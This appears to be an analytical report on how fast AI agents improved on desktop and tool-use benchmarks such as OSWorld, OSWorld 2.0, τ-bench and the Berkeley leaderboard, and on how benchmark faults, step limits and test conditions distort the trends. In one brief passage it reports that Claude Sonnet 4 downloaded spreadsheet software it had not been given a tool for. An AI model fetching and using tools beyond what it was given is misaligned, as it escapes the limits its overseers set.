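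## Desktop computer use: OSWorld and its revisions

Scores on OSWorld, a popular benchmark for desktop agents, go back to April 2024, five months before o1-preview came out. The best score rose from 12% that month to 61% in September 2025 and 90% in July 2026. In percentage points, the pace more than doubled after October 2024. Most of that speedup disappears when scores are converted to log-odds, and whether any of it remains depends on which 2024 scores the analyst starts from.

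### How a task works

*OSWORLD* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 369 tasks for Ubuntu, a version of Linux, that use programs such as LibreOffice, Chrome and the GIMP image editor. In one task, the agent must fill each blank cell in part of a spreadsheet with the value from the cell above. A set-up script starts a virtual machine, downloads the spreadsheet and opens it. The agent receives a screenshot, a text list of the items on screen (the accessibility tree) or both, and responds with Python code that clicks, types or moves the mouse. Xie and colleagues allowed 15 steps per task.

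Afterwards, a checking script retrieves the spreadsheet and compares it with a correct version. Checks vary by task. If the agent was asked to delete Amazon's cookies, for example, the script checks the browser's cookie store. The score depends only on the final state. The benchmark has 134 checking functions, and nine students spent about 1,800 hours building and testing the tasks.

Thirty of the tasks are deliberately impossible, usually because the program lacks the requested feature, and the agent passes by declaring that the task can't be done. An agent that declared every task impossible would score 8.1%. Xie and colleagues tested six models with screenshots alone, and the best scored 5.8%. The highest score in the study, 12.24%, came from GPT-4 with the accessibility tree. That is about 15 tasks more than an agent would pass by declaring every task impossible, so any trend on OSWorld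 starts from close to no skill.

Computer science students who had never seen the tasks or the software completed 72.36% of the tasks, taking a median of just under two minutes per task. Their success rate was between 70% and 75% for every type of software. GPT-4 completed about a quarter of the tasks in everyday programs such as Chrome, but fewer than 4% of those in office software and fewer than 3% of those that involved several programs.

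### The record since April 2024

The table lists the main record scores. Scores up to January 2025, and those of Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4, come from the systems' developers or from Xie and colleagues. The rest come from the *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results kept by Yutori, a company that sells its own agents.

| Date | System | Score | Log-odds | Conditions |
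|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | GPT-4 | 12.2% | −1.97 | Accessibility tree, 15 steps |
| October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | 22.0% | −1.27 | Screenshots, extra steps |
| January 2025 | OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent | 38.1% | −0.49 | Screenshots, up to 200 steps |
| May 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 42.2% | −0.31 | Anthropic's own test |
| August 2025 | CoACT-1 | 60.8% | 0.44 | Can also run code, 150 steps |
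| September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.4% | 0.46 | Anthropic's own test |
| October 2025 | Agent S3 with GPT-5 | 69.9% | 0.84 | Can also run code, best of ten attempts |
| December 2025 | Agent S3 with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 | 72.6% | 0.97 | Can also run code, best of ten attempts |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 75.0% | 1.10 | Screenshots |
| May 2026 | Pointer with Claude Opus 4.7 | 83.6% | 1.63 | Can also run code, 100 steps |
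| July 2026 | Intelligence-Indeed Agent | 90.2% | 2.22 | Can also run code, 100 steps |

Test conditions differ enough to affect the trend. OpenAI's *CUA eval extra information* (2025) says the model behind Operator had a limit of 200 steps and a prompt with tips, such as copying and pasting text instead of retyping it. OpenAI also moved Ubuntu's dock of program icons to the right side of the screen, which improved the score slightly.

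As on BrowseComp, one company's releases can be a poor guide to the overall pace. OpenAI reports that its standard model's score rose from 47.3% with GPT-5.2 to 75.0% with GPT-5.4, a gain of 1.2 log-odds units in about three months. But other systems had already passed 70% before GPT-5.4, so most of that gain was OpenAI catching up.

### Did the pace change after October 2024?

The best score rose by 9.8 points in the roughly six months between the OSWorld paper and the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and then by 39.4 points in the eleven months to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The pace therefore increased by about 130%, from 18 points a year to 42. In log-odds, it increased by about 40%, from 1.3 units a year to 1.8. Points exaggerate the change because scores started near the bottom of the scale, where the same gain in log-odds adds fewer points than it does near the middle, which they crossed later.

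Even the 40% is uncertain, because each pace comes from only two scores. The two paces differ by 0.5 units a year, and the sampling error from testing on 369 tasks is alone enough to give that difference a margin of about one unit a year either way.

The first interval also compares two kinds of agent. GPT-4 scored 12.2% using a text list of every button's position, whereas Claude had only screenshots, which was harder in 2024. The best screenshot-only score in April 2024 was 5.8%. Claude's 22.0% also came from a run with extra steps, and it scored 14.9% without them. The next table shows how much these choices matter. In the rows with short step limits, Claude's 14.9% is assumed to come from a run with the usual 15 steps. Those rows end with Claude Sonnet 4.5's score at that limit, 42.9%.

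| Scores compared | Log-odds a year, before | Log-odds a year, after |
|---|---|---|
| Any input: 12.2%, 22.0%, 61.4% | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| Screenshots only: 5.8%, 22.0%, 61.4% | 2.9 | 1.8 |
| Screenshots and short step limits: 5.8%, 14.9%, 42.9% | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| As above, but with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the first of the new agents: 5.8% to 7.8%, then 14.9% to 42.9% | 0.6 | 1.6 |

When the kind of input is held constant, progress slowed either slightly or substantially, depending on the comparison. The last row shows a speedup instead, because it treats the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the start of the new period rather than the end of the old one. This is reasonable, since Anthropic had trained that model to operate a computer. The best earlier screenshot-only score was 7.8%. Agents then appear to have improved slowly until October 2024, jumped by 0.7 units when the upgraded Claude came out, and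 improved more than twice as fast afterward as before. But this estimate of the old pace depends on the difference between 5.8% and 7.8%, which is about seven tasks, and both scores are below the 8.1% that an agent would get for giving up on every task.

OSWorld therefore provides no usable measurement of how fast agents improved before labs began training them for desktop work. Getting one would require running several models from 2023 and 2024 on the current tasks, with the same inputs and step limit.

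The later pace is much better established. From CoACT-1 in August 2025 to the Intelligence-Indeed Agent in July 2026, the record rose by 1.8 units a year, the same rate as in the eleven months before Claude Sonnet 4.5. Whatever happened in late 2024, progress on OSWorld neither slowed down nor sped up again afterwards.

### The repairs of July 2025

A repaired version of the benchmark, OSWorld-Verified, replaced the original halfway through this record. XLANG Lab, the University of Hong Kong group that maintains OSWorld, had collected about 300 reports of faults from AI companies and other users. About ten people spent roughly two months checking the reports and fixing the faults, according to XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025).

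Some of the faults came from changes outside the benchmark. Shopping and travel sites had added tests to block automated visitors, other sites had changed their layout or removed a feature that a task required, and booking tasks had gone out of date. Other faults had been there from the start. One task asks for double spacing in the first two paragraphs of a document, and the checker had rejected some correct answers because of how they treated the empty line between the paragraphs.

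A third group of faults depended on the speed of the computer running the test. In one task, the user wants a picture inserted at the cursor. The set-up script put the cursor in position by pressing the down key eight times, which failed if LibreOffice was still loading. XLANG Lab made the script wait, and moved the tests from individual researchers' computers to Amazon's cloud, where up to 50 virtual machines can run at once. The time for a full test fell from more than ten hours to less than one.

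To keep scores comparable, XLANG Lab mostly changed the checkers and left the instructions alone where it could. But a better checker can still raise the same agent's score. Suppose faults make a tenth of the tasks impossible, and the repairs fix all of those tasks. An agent that completes half of the working tasks would go from 45% to 50%, a gain of 0.2 log-odds units, and one that completes 80% of them would go from 72% to 80%, a gain of 0.44. At 1.8 units a year, these gains equal about six weeks and three months of progress, respectively. XLANG Lab also began to give partial credit on some document tasks that used to be all or nothing, which can raise but not lower the score of an agent that gets most of a document right.

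The original benchmark probably got harder until July 2025 because websites kept changing, and the repairs then made it easier all at once. Both effects make progress look faster in the later period. If the highest possible score was 85% before the repairs and 95% after them, adjusting for this reduces the speedup in the any-input scores from about 40% to about 30%.

The repairs probably did not change OSWorld scores dramatically. Anthropic reported 42.2% for Claude Sonnet 4 on the original version, and XLANG Lab measured 41.4% and 43.9% on the repaired version with different step limits. OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent scored lower on the repaired version than in OpenAI's own test. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the repairs, because the prompts and step limits also differed. Running one agent on both versions under the same settings would show how much the repairs changed scores.

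Epoch AI found that XLANG Lab updated about another 10% of the task instructions after July 2025, a practice Epoch AI calls highly unusual for a benchmark that is supposed to stay fixed. XLANG Lab's *OSWorld* website also allows developers to leave out eight tasks that need a Google Drive account. For an agent that would fail all eight, this raises a score of 60% to 61.3%, a bigger difference than Claude Sonnet 4.5's lead over CoACT-1.

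Readers can't always tell from the name which version a developer used. Many people still call the repaired version "OSWorld", and Anthropic corrected the name to "OSWorld-Verified" throughout the Claude Opus 4.6 system card.

### The reruns under common conditions

With the repaired version, XLANG Lab began running other developers' agents itself, on the same infrastructure and with fixed step limits. The results are the best data available for comparing agents on OSWorld. Two of the systems below pair Jedi, a small model trained to find the right place to click, with a larger model that decides what to do.

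| System | 15 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with Jedi | 26.8% | 27.0% | 29.3% |
| o3 | 9.1% | 17.2% | 23.0% |
| o3 with Jedi | 42.4% | 50.6% | 51.0% |
| OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent | 26.0% | 31.3% | 30.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.1% | 35.8% | 35.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 31.2% | 43.9% | 41.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.9% | 58.1% | 62.9% |
| CoACT-1 | 39.8% | 56.4% | 59.9% |

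CoACT-1 reached its best score, 60.76%, with 150 steps. XLANG Lab also reports about 5% for GPT-4o without Jedi. That score probably comes from the 2024 paper, which reported 5.03%, so it can't be fairly compared with the reruns.

General models scored low in 2024 largely because they clicked inaccurately. With Jedi, a clicking tool, GPT-4o scored 26.8% in 15 steps, almost the same as OpenAI's specially trained agent at that limit. o3 on its own scored barely more than an agent that gives up on every task, so reasoning did little for a model that couldn't click accurately. An analyst who starts a trend with GPT-4o's 5% without Jedi will credit later models with a large gain that a 2024 model could have made with a better clicking tool.

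Measured progress also depends on the step limit. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 seven months later, Anthropic's models improved by 1.2 log-odds units a year with a limit of 15 steps and by 1.9 with a limit of 100. Newer models gain more from extra steps, perhaps because they detect and correct their mistakes. The record mixes gains from better models with gains from higher step limits, since the early scores used 15 steps and the later ones used 100 or more.

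Mixing developers' own results with reruns creates a similar problem. OpenAI reported 38.1% for its agent, while the reruns gave 30.5% with 100 steps. From that agent in January 2025 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September, the pace is 1.4 units a year using developers' scores for both and 2.0 using rerun scores for both. This difference in pace is larger than the apparent change of pace in late 2024.

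XLANG Lab wrote in its July 2025 post that higher scores across all types of system demonstrated accelerating progress. Scores rose a lot in the reruns, but nearly all the systems tested came out in 2025, so the reruns provide no earlier rate of progress for comparison.

### What kind of ability the tasks require

An agent can score higher on OSWorld without getting better at using a mouse and a screen. Epoch AI went through every task and found that about 15% can be done just by typing commands in a terminal. In another 30%, an agent can replace much of the intended clicking with commands or a short Python script. In the spreadsheet task described earlier, for example, a few lines of code can fill the blank cells. Epoch AI also found cases in which Claude Sonnet 4 downloaded software for editing spreadsheets, although its developers had not given it a tool for running code.

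Labs trained their models heavily on programming in 2025, which could have raised OSWorld scores considerably. In an extreme case, better programming would raise an agent's success rate from 20% to 80% on the 45% of tasks where code helps, while its success rate on the other tasks stayed at 20%. Its overall score would then rise from 20% to 47%. This increase of 1.3 log-odds units is about three-quarters of the actual gain between October 2024 and September 2025.

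The leaderboard contains some evidence against an effect that large. In August 2026, the best system without a special tool for running code was Claude Fable 5, which scored 86.0%, only about four points below the record. Code is relevant to fewer than half of the tasks, so a score that high also requires success on many tasks where the agent must use the graphical interface.

Most of the tasks are short, with a median of six actions and only 12% needing more than 20. But their instructions are often vague, and Epoch AI's two reviewers disagreed about some of them. One task is to align text boxes on three slides right, centre and left, and interpreting this instruction may be harder than carrying it out. It could mean moving the boxes or aligning the text inside them, and on two of the slides several boxes form a group.

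Epoch AI also found serious errors in about 10% of the tasks, which it considers normal for an AI benchmark. Some checkers are too strict. One rental car task specifies only the dates, but its checker also requires pick-up and return at noon. Other checkers are too lenient. When a spreadsheet is zoomed in too far, one checker accepts any amount of zooming out, even if the cells become too small to read. About 10% of tasks still depend on live websites.

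Agents can score above 90% even though a tenth of the tasks contain errors, because a lenient checker passes an agent that a correct one would fail. The record of 90.2% means that agents pass at least some of the faulty tasks, or that XLANG Lab has since repaired them. Either way, scores near 90% are no longer a good measure of the pace of progress. If the true ceiling is 95%, the record rose by 2.4 units a year from August 2025 to July 2026, rather than the 1.8 calculated without a ceiling.

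### Scores above the human baseline

In December 2025, Agent S3 scored 72.6%, the first official result above the students' 72.36%. It ran each task ten times and selected one attempt. With a single attempt per task, it scored 66.0%. Three months later, GPT-5.4 scored 75.0%, which OpenAI described as surpassing human performance.

That comparison favors the agents. The students worked on the tasks in early 2024, before the repairs, and some of their failures were probably due to faulty checkers or instructions that have since changed. They also had no experience with the software, and someone who uses LibreOffice every day would probably have done better. Nobody has published a human score on the repaired tasks. Still, by mid-2026 the best agents scored 14 to 18 points above the human baseline, and they were probably more reliable than newcomers to the software on tasks of this length.

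### OSWorld 2.0

In June 2026, XLANG Lab released a successor, described in *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026). Its 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, 48 times the median in the original. The agent can take up to 500 steps.

One task is to claim back travel expenses. The agent has to read the company's rules, find receipts in an email account and charges in a bank account, and take the employee's details from an old claim. A new email may arrive partway through and change what the claim should contain. If the evidence is inconsistent, the agent is supposed to ask the user, played by another language model, before submitting anything. The tasks use copies of email, banking and business sites that XLANG Lab runs, so changes to real websites can't break them.

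Tasks have an average of 27 checkpoints, and the researchers report two scores. Full completion is the share of tasks in which the agent passes every checkpoint. The partial score is the average share of available credit the agent earns.

| Model | Full completion | Partial score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.3% | 41.5% |
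| Kimi K2.6 | 4.6% | 22.1% |

Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified. The drop to about 20% on the new tasks reflects their length and the requirement to get everything right. An agent with an independent 95% chance of passing each of 27 checkpoints would complete only 25% of the tasks. At 98%, it would complete 58%. A small improvement in reliability can therefore greatly increase the share of tasks an agent fully completes.

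Real failures are not independent, and models can rank differently on the two scores. GPT-5.5 had a slightly higher partial score than Claude Opus 4.7 but finished fewer tasks. When limited to one tool call at a time, Claude Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.7 had almost the same partial score (49.3% and 49.1%), but Opus 4.8 completed 18.5% of the tasks and Opus 4.7 completed 13.9%. There were only 108 tasks, so each of these gaps in full completion is about five tasks and could be due to chance.

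The agents could generally operate the software, but they failed because they forgot conditions in the instructions, missed new messages, guessed when they should have asked, or didn't check their work. Of the models compared by task length, the best completed about a quarter of the tasks that take people less than 45 minutes, and none completed any that take more than about two and three-quarter hours.

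Partial scores rose quickly over the following months. Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) lists 70.6% for Claude Opus 5, 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra and 77.9% for Claude Fable 5.1 as of 3 September 2026. The record had risen by 23 points since the benchmark's release in late June. XLANG Lab ran the first models, but its official leaderboard had not changed since 25 June, and the newer scores come from other sources. Yutori lists only partial scores, and models with similarly high partial scores can finish very different numbers of tasks, so we can't conclude that Claude Fable 5.1 can complete most of these tasks from start to finish.

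The step limit also affects scores here. With 150 steps, GPT-5.5 had a partial score of 46.7% and Claude Opus 4.7 had 20.3%, but with 500 steps both scored about 49%. GPT-5.5 could send several actions per step, while Claude Opus 4.7 sent one at a time in these runs, so GPT-5.5 could do more in the same number of steps.

OSWorld 2.0 can't show whether progress sped up in 2025, because the oldest model with a published score, Claude Sonnet 4.6, dates from February 2026. Testing older models would add little. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed only about nine of the 108 tasks, so agents from 2024 would probably complete none or almost none, which is too few to measure how fast they were improving. Their partial scores would be more useful for this than their completion rates.

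## Conversational tool use and function calling: τ-bench and the Berkeley leaderboard

The main benchmark for customer-service agents, τ-bench, came out in June 2024, three months before o1-preview. Its developers also tested models from 2023. Scores rose slowly until mid-2024 and much faster over the next nine months, but the test conditions also changed. In a later phone-support version, the best score rose from about half of the tasks to nearly all within months. Airline scores rose more slowly, partly because many airline tasks are faulty.

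### A task from start to finish

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn et al., 2024) has 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline. In one shop task, GPT-4 plays a customer called Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The shop's policy allows only one return or exchange per delivered order. According to instructions the agent can't see, Mei prefers whichever saves more money if only one is possible, and she wants to know both amounts.

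The agent receives the policy and a set of tools for reading and changing the shop's database. It has to identify Mei, look up the order and the prices, work out the two savings ($54.04 and $41.64), and then return only the water bottle. Afterwards, a program checks that the database matches the correct final state and that the agent's messages contain both amounts. The agent can word its messages as it likes and look things up in any order. The check misses some mistakes, such as returning the bottle without asking Mei to confirm, which the policy requires.

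The airline's policy is more complicated than the shop's. Baggage allowances depend on cabin and membership level, and cancellations have special rules. Yao and colleagues removed the policies from the prompt to see how much agents relied on them. GPT-4o's score fell only from 61.2% to 56.8% in the shop, where common sense is often enough, but from 33.2% to 10.8% at the airline.

The τ-bench paper also examines 40 of GPT-4o's failed attempts at the retail tasks. Four failed because of errors in the customer's instructions. In just over half of the other 36, the agent gave the customer wrong information or entered a wrong detail, such as the wrong lamp. In a quarter of the 36, it took the wrong kind of action, and in most of the others it did only part of what the customer had asked.

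### Succeeding every time

A company that handles thousands of refunds needs an agent that gets the same request right every time. Yao and colleagues therefore introduced pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all k attempts at a task. If each attempt has an independent 80% chance of success, the chance of five successes in a row is 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

The older measure pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. For the same agent, pass@5 is 1 − 0.2⁵, or 99.97%. This measure suits programming, where a developer can run tests and keep the attempt that works, but is less suited to customer service, where the agent usually gets one chance.

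To estimate both from n runs of a task with c successes, let C(n, k) be the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. Then

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k) and pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

averaged over all tasks. With six successes in eight runs, pass^2 is 15/28, or 54%, and pass@2 is 27/28, or 96%.

pass^k depends on how an agent's successes are spread across tasks, as well as on its average success rate. An agent with an 80% chance of solving each task has a pass^5 of 33%, but one that always solves four-fifths of the tasks and never solves the others has a pass^5 of 80%. GPT-4o was between these extremes. It averaged 61% on the shop tasks, and its pass^8 was just under 25%. If every task had been equally hard for it, its pass^8 would have been only 2%.

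The apparent pace of progress also depends on k, the number of attempts that must all succeed. If an agent's success rate on every task rises from 50% to 80%, it gains 1.4 log-odds units, but its pass^5 rises from 3% to 33%, a gain of 2.7 units. A trend should therefore use the same k throughout.

### The original τ-bench, 2023 to early 2025

Yao and colleagues tested the first two models below under the same conditions. The other scores come from Anthropic's announcements.

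| Model | Release | Shop | Log-odds | Airline | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (32k version) | 2023 | 56.5% | 0.26 | 33.0% | −0.71 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 61.2% | 0.46 | 35.2% | −0.61 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | October 2024 | 69.2% | 0.81 | 46.0% | −0.16 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 81.2% | 1.46 | 58.4% | 0.34 |

OpenAI's models gained only 0.2 log-odds units on the shop tasks in roughly a year. In the nine months after GPT-4o, the best score in the table rose by 1.0 unit. The airline scores followed the same pattern, rising by 0.1 and then 0.95. Taken at face value, this is a large acceleration, and the τ-bench record, unlike BrowseComp's, also shows the earlier pace.

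Reasoning models can't explain all of the later gain. About a third of it on the shop tasks, and almost half on the airline tasks, had already come with the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was not a reasoning model.

Differences in test conditions explain an unknown part of the rest. Yao and colleagues gave agents a plain prompt and at most 30 actions. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic raised the limit to 100 steps and added instructions to the airline policy encouraging the model to write down its plans. Yao and colleagues had also refined the customers' instructions by repeatedly running GPT-4 Turbo on the tasks, which may have favoured OpenAI's older models and made the first gain look smaller or larger than it was.

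The airline figures are weaker evidence than the shop figures. GPT-4o's 35.2% is below the 38% that an agent would get by doing nothing, so the airline record, like OSWorld's, starts at a level that shows no skill. With only 50 tasks, each score also has a sampling error of about 14 points either way.

### τ²-bench and the phone-support tasks

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) revised the shop and airline tasks and added a third domain, telecom, in which the customer also has to act. In a typical task, the customer's phone shows "No Service". The agent can look up the account but can't touch the phone, so it has to ask the customer to check the settings, turn off airplane mode and reseat the SIM card. The simulated customer has 30 tools for operating a simulated phone. A task counts as solved if the phone works at the end.

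A program built these tasks by combining small faults, each with a known fix. It produced 2,285 tasks from 15 groups of faults, and the researchers selected 114 of them. The program also confirmed that each task is solved once all the listed fixes are made, and not before. This rules out many of the errors people make when writing tasks by hand.

The table combines the first results with scores that OpenAI and Anthropic later reported for their own models.

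| Model | Release | Shop | Airline | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 74% | 56% | 34% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 81.1% | 62.6% | 96.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 86.2% | 70.0% | 98.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 91.9% | | 99.3% |

The best telecom score in the original study was 49%, by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Two months after the study came out, GPT-5 had raised the record by 3.4 log-odds units. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 99.3%, which is less than one failure on average per run through the 114 tasks, so telecom is no longer useful for measuring progress. From GPT-4.1 to Claude Sonnet 4.5, released less than six months later, scores rose by 4.6 units on telecom, 0.8 on retail and 0.6 on airline.

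The telecom jump shows how quickly agents can master a narrow kind of task, but it doesn't establish that progress accelerated, because the oldest model that Barres and colleagues tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, came out in February 2025. The telecom problems are all combinations of the same few faults, the policy describes how to diagnose them, and a program can check the result. Those features would make similar tasks easy to generate for reinforcement learning, although neither company has said that such training caused the jump.

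Reasoning alone was not enough to do well on telecom in spring 2025. The reasoning model o4-mini scored 42%, which was better than GPT-4.1, released by OpenAI in the same week, but worse than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Much of the difficulty came from working with the customer. When Barres and colleagues let the agent operate the phone itself, the success rate rose by 18 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 25 for o4-mini. Long tasks were hard in both setups, and with a customer involved, both models solved almost none that needed more than seven actions.

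### Why airline scores rose more slowly

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit by Cuadron and colleagues that found errors in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks. Some answer keys contain the wrong passenger details, and others require the agent to cancel a flight against the policy. Other tasks are ambiguous or involve changes to dates that have already passed.

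The Princeton researchers dropped the 24 bad tasks without repairing any and kept the other 26. Princeton's *Benchmark* page for all 50 tasks lists a best score of 58.8% among 13 agents, while the best score on the 26 clean tasks is 83.1%. The apparent plateau below 60% was therefore largely a result of the bad tasks.

GPT-5.2's scores give a rough idea of the ceiling. Princeton's *GPT-5.2 (xhigh) on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports that the model scored 67.7% on the clean tasks at its highest reasoning setting. It scored 51.6% on the full set. If both scores come from the same runs, it passed about 34% of the faulty tasks. An agent that solved every clean task and passed the faulty ones at that rate would score 68% overall.

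The faults also make progress look slower than it was. On the clean tasks, the best of the 13 agents is 2.3 log-odds units ahead of the worst. On all 50 tasks the gap is 1.7, so including the faulty tasks shrinks it by more than a quarter. Since the weaker agents are mostly older, an analyst who used the full set would underestimate the later pace in particular.

The revised tasks still had some problems. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, it described a τ²-bench task in which a customer wanted to change a basic economy ticket, which the policy forbids. The benchmark's reference answer was to refuse. Claude found a solution the policy allowed, which was to upgrade the cabin and then change the flight, but the checker marked this as a failure. A more capable agent can therefore lose points on tasks that a less capable one passes by refusing.

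Errors by the simulated customer are another reason for the gap between domains. Barres and colleagues had two people review each of 200 conversations in which GPT-4.1 played both the customer and the agent.

| Domain | Conversations with a customer error | Conversations with an error that made success impossible |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | 47% | 13% |
| Shop | 40% | 12% |
| Telecom | 16% | 6% |

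Simulated customers made fewer errors in telecom tasks because the simulated phone determined most of what they could do and report. At these error rates, a perfect agent would score about 87% on airline tasks, 88% on retail and 94% on telecom. Claude Opus 4.6 scored higher than that on retail and telecom, so either the error rates from these small samples were too high or the simulated customers have since improved. If the customers have improved, that accounts for part of the rise in scores.

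The model that plays the customer has changed several times. Yao and colleagues used GPT-4, Barres and colleagues used GPT-4.1, and Steel.dev lists runs with GPT-5.2 as the customer next to scores from the labs' own tests. OpenAI's retail results with a better customer model, mentioned earlier, show that this choice matters.

Labs also write their own prompts. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic added advice targeting the model's known mistakes to the airline and telecom policies. It also changed the prompt for the simulated telecom customer, which had sometimes ended conversations incorrectly. Such changes are reasonable when a company deploys an agent, but they mean that the τ²-bench table compares combinations of model, prompt and customer rather than models alone.

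It isn't always clear which version of the benchmark a score comes from. LLM Stats' *TAU-bench Airline* lists Claude Sonnet 4.5's 70.0% as the record on the original tasks, although Anthropic published it as a τ²-bench score. Airline scores may have kept rising in 2026. A leaderboard on ai-router.triadasite.ru, apparently copied from another site, lists several of that year's models at about 80% on τ²-bench's airline tasks.

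### Did reliability improve as fast as accuracy?

An agent can become more accurate and still be hard to rely on, for example if nobody can predict which requests it will get wrong. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between March 2024 and May 2026 on the clean airline tasks and on GAIA. They aimed to measure reliability separately from accuracy, and their overall score is the average of three parts:

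- Consistency is whether repeated runs of the same task lead to the same outcome, by similar steps and at similar cost.
- Predictability is whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results.
- Robustness is whether the agent still succeeds after a tool fails, a data format changes or the customer phrases the request differently.

The researchers planned five runs of each task, with randomness in the models' output set as low as possible. They also made tool calls fail 20% of the time, reworded each request in five ways and asked each agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. They report safety separately because an average could hide a rare but severe mistake.

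They conclude that two years of large accuracy gains brought only small gains in reliability, which improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. The table shows three of the models on the clean airline tasks, using figures from Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and the matching pages for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5. The last two columns are calculated from the published accuracy and consistency scores.

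| Model | Release | Accuracy | Reliability score | Same outcome in every run | Solved in every run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 20.5% | 0.70 | 19 of 26 tasks | 1 to 3 tasks |
| GPT-5.2, without reasoning | December 2025 | 60.3% | 0.81 | 20 of 26 tasks | 12 or 13 tasks |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 79.5% | 0.89 | 21 of 26 tasks | 18 or 19 tasks |

These figures fit three runs per task, not five. GPT-5.5's 79.5%, for example, is 62 successes out of 78.

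In the last two columns, the share of tasks with the same outcome in every run barely changed, while the share solved in every run rose from almost none to about 70%. Claude 3 Haiku's outcomes were consistent mainly because it failed the same tasks in every run. The study measures consistency of outcome as (2p − 1)², where p is the success rate on a task, so an agent that always fails gets the same full mark as one that always succeeds. This is a sensible way to separate reliability from accuracy, but pass^k is more useful to a company that wants to know what share of requests an agent will handle correctly every time. On that measure, reliability improved a great deal.

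From Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5, accuracy rose by about 28 points a year and the reliability score by about 0.09 a year. This comparison probably overstates both trends, because Claude 3 Haiku was a small, cheap model even in 2024 and GPT-5.5 was one of the best available in 2026.

Here too, how far reliability seems to lag depends on the scale. In *New Paper*, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan note that a straight line through their early results would reach perfect reliability in about three years. They don't believe that forecast, because they expect the step from 90% to 99% to be about as hard as the step from 99% to 99.9%. On a scale that treats those steps as equal, reliability on the airline tasks improved only moderately more slowly than the success rate. Between Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-5.5, the failure rate halved about every 13 months, and the shortfall from a perfect reliability score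 about every 17.

There is no good evidence that reliability accelerated. Only three of the 15 models came out before o1-preview, which is too few to establish an earlier pace. All three date from March to July 2024, and two were small models. The recent results don't suggest a speed-up either. GPT-5.5 scored 0.89, well above GPT-5.2, but a model from January 2026 or earlier had already reached 0.88 under a stricter version of the formula. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* also describes the latest improvements on τ-bench as small.

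The change of formula could easily make progress look faster than it was. The first version of the study gave a consistency score of zero to any task with mixed results, even one that an agent solved four times out of five. The corrected version gives that task 0.36. GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting scored 0.54 for outcome consistency under the old formula, and GPT-5.2 without reasoning scored 0.80 under the new one. Anyone who combined the two sets of results would see a large improvement that came mostly from the new formula.

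Reasoning models were more reliable overall than other models, but on τ-bench they were not significantly more consistent. Newer models broke the airline's rules less often than older ones, though wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation.

### The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard

The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley started in early 2024, tests the more basic skill of turning a request into a correct function call. Given "What's the weather in Boston in Celsius?", for example, the model should call the weather function with the right city and unit. Yao and colleagues criticised such benchmarks because the user provides all the information at the start, so the agent never has to ask a question or get permission.

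The leaderboard has since changed considerably. The first version mostly tested single requests, including some that need several calls at once and some where the model should recognise that no available function fits. The second version, released in August 2024, added functions and requests from real users. The third came out in September 2024, the same month as o1-preview, and added conversations in which each step depends on earlier ones. For these, a checker compares the simulated system's state with the correct state, much as τ-bench does. The fourth version, from 2025, added web searches and tasks that require the agent to store information and retrieve it later.

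The overall score averages the category scores, so it depends on which categories a version includes. In this invented example, a newer model is better in every category.

| | Single calls | Conversations | Agent tasks | Average of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 90% | 40% | 20% | 50% |
| Newer model | 92% | 65% | 50% | 69% |

If the older model's score comes from a version with only single calls and the newer one's from a version with all three categories, the record seems to fall from 90% to 69%. Adding back a constant can't fix this, because the change of version lowers the older model's score by 40 points and the newer one's by 23. An analyst can instead run the older models on the new version, or follow a single category whose tasks have stayed the same, though single calls leave strong models little room to improve.

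A new version can also make one type of model look better than another. Reasoning helps little when a request maps directly onto one function, and more when the model has to plan several steps. If a new version gives more weight to multi-step tasks, reasoning models may move up the ranking without having improved. Comparisons between reasoning and non-reasoning models therefore need to stay within one version, and preferably one category, and should use the same method of calling functions. The leaderboard lists some models twice, once with built-in function calling and once with calls written as ordinary text. On τ-bench, Yao and colleagues found that the built-in method worked better for the strongest models.

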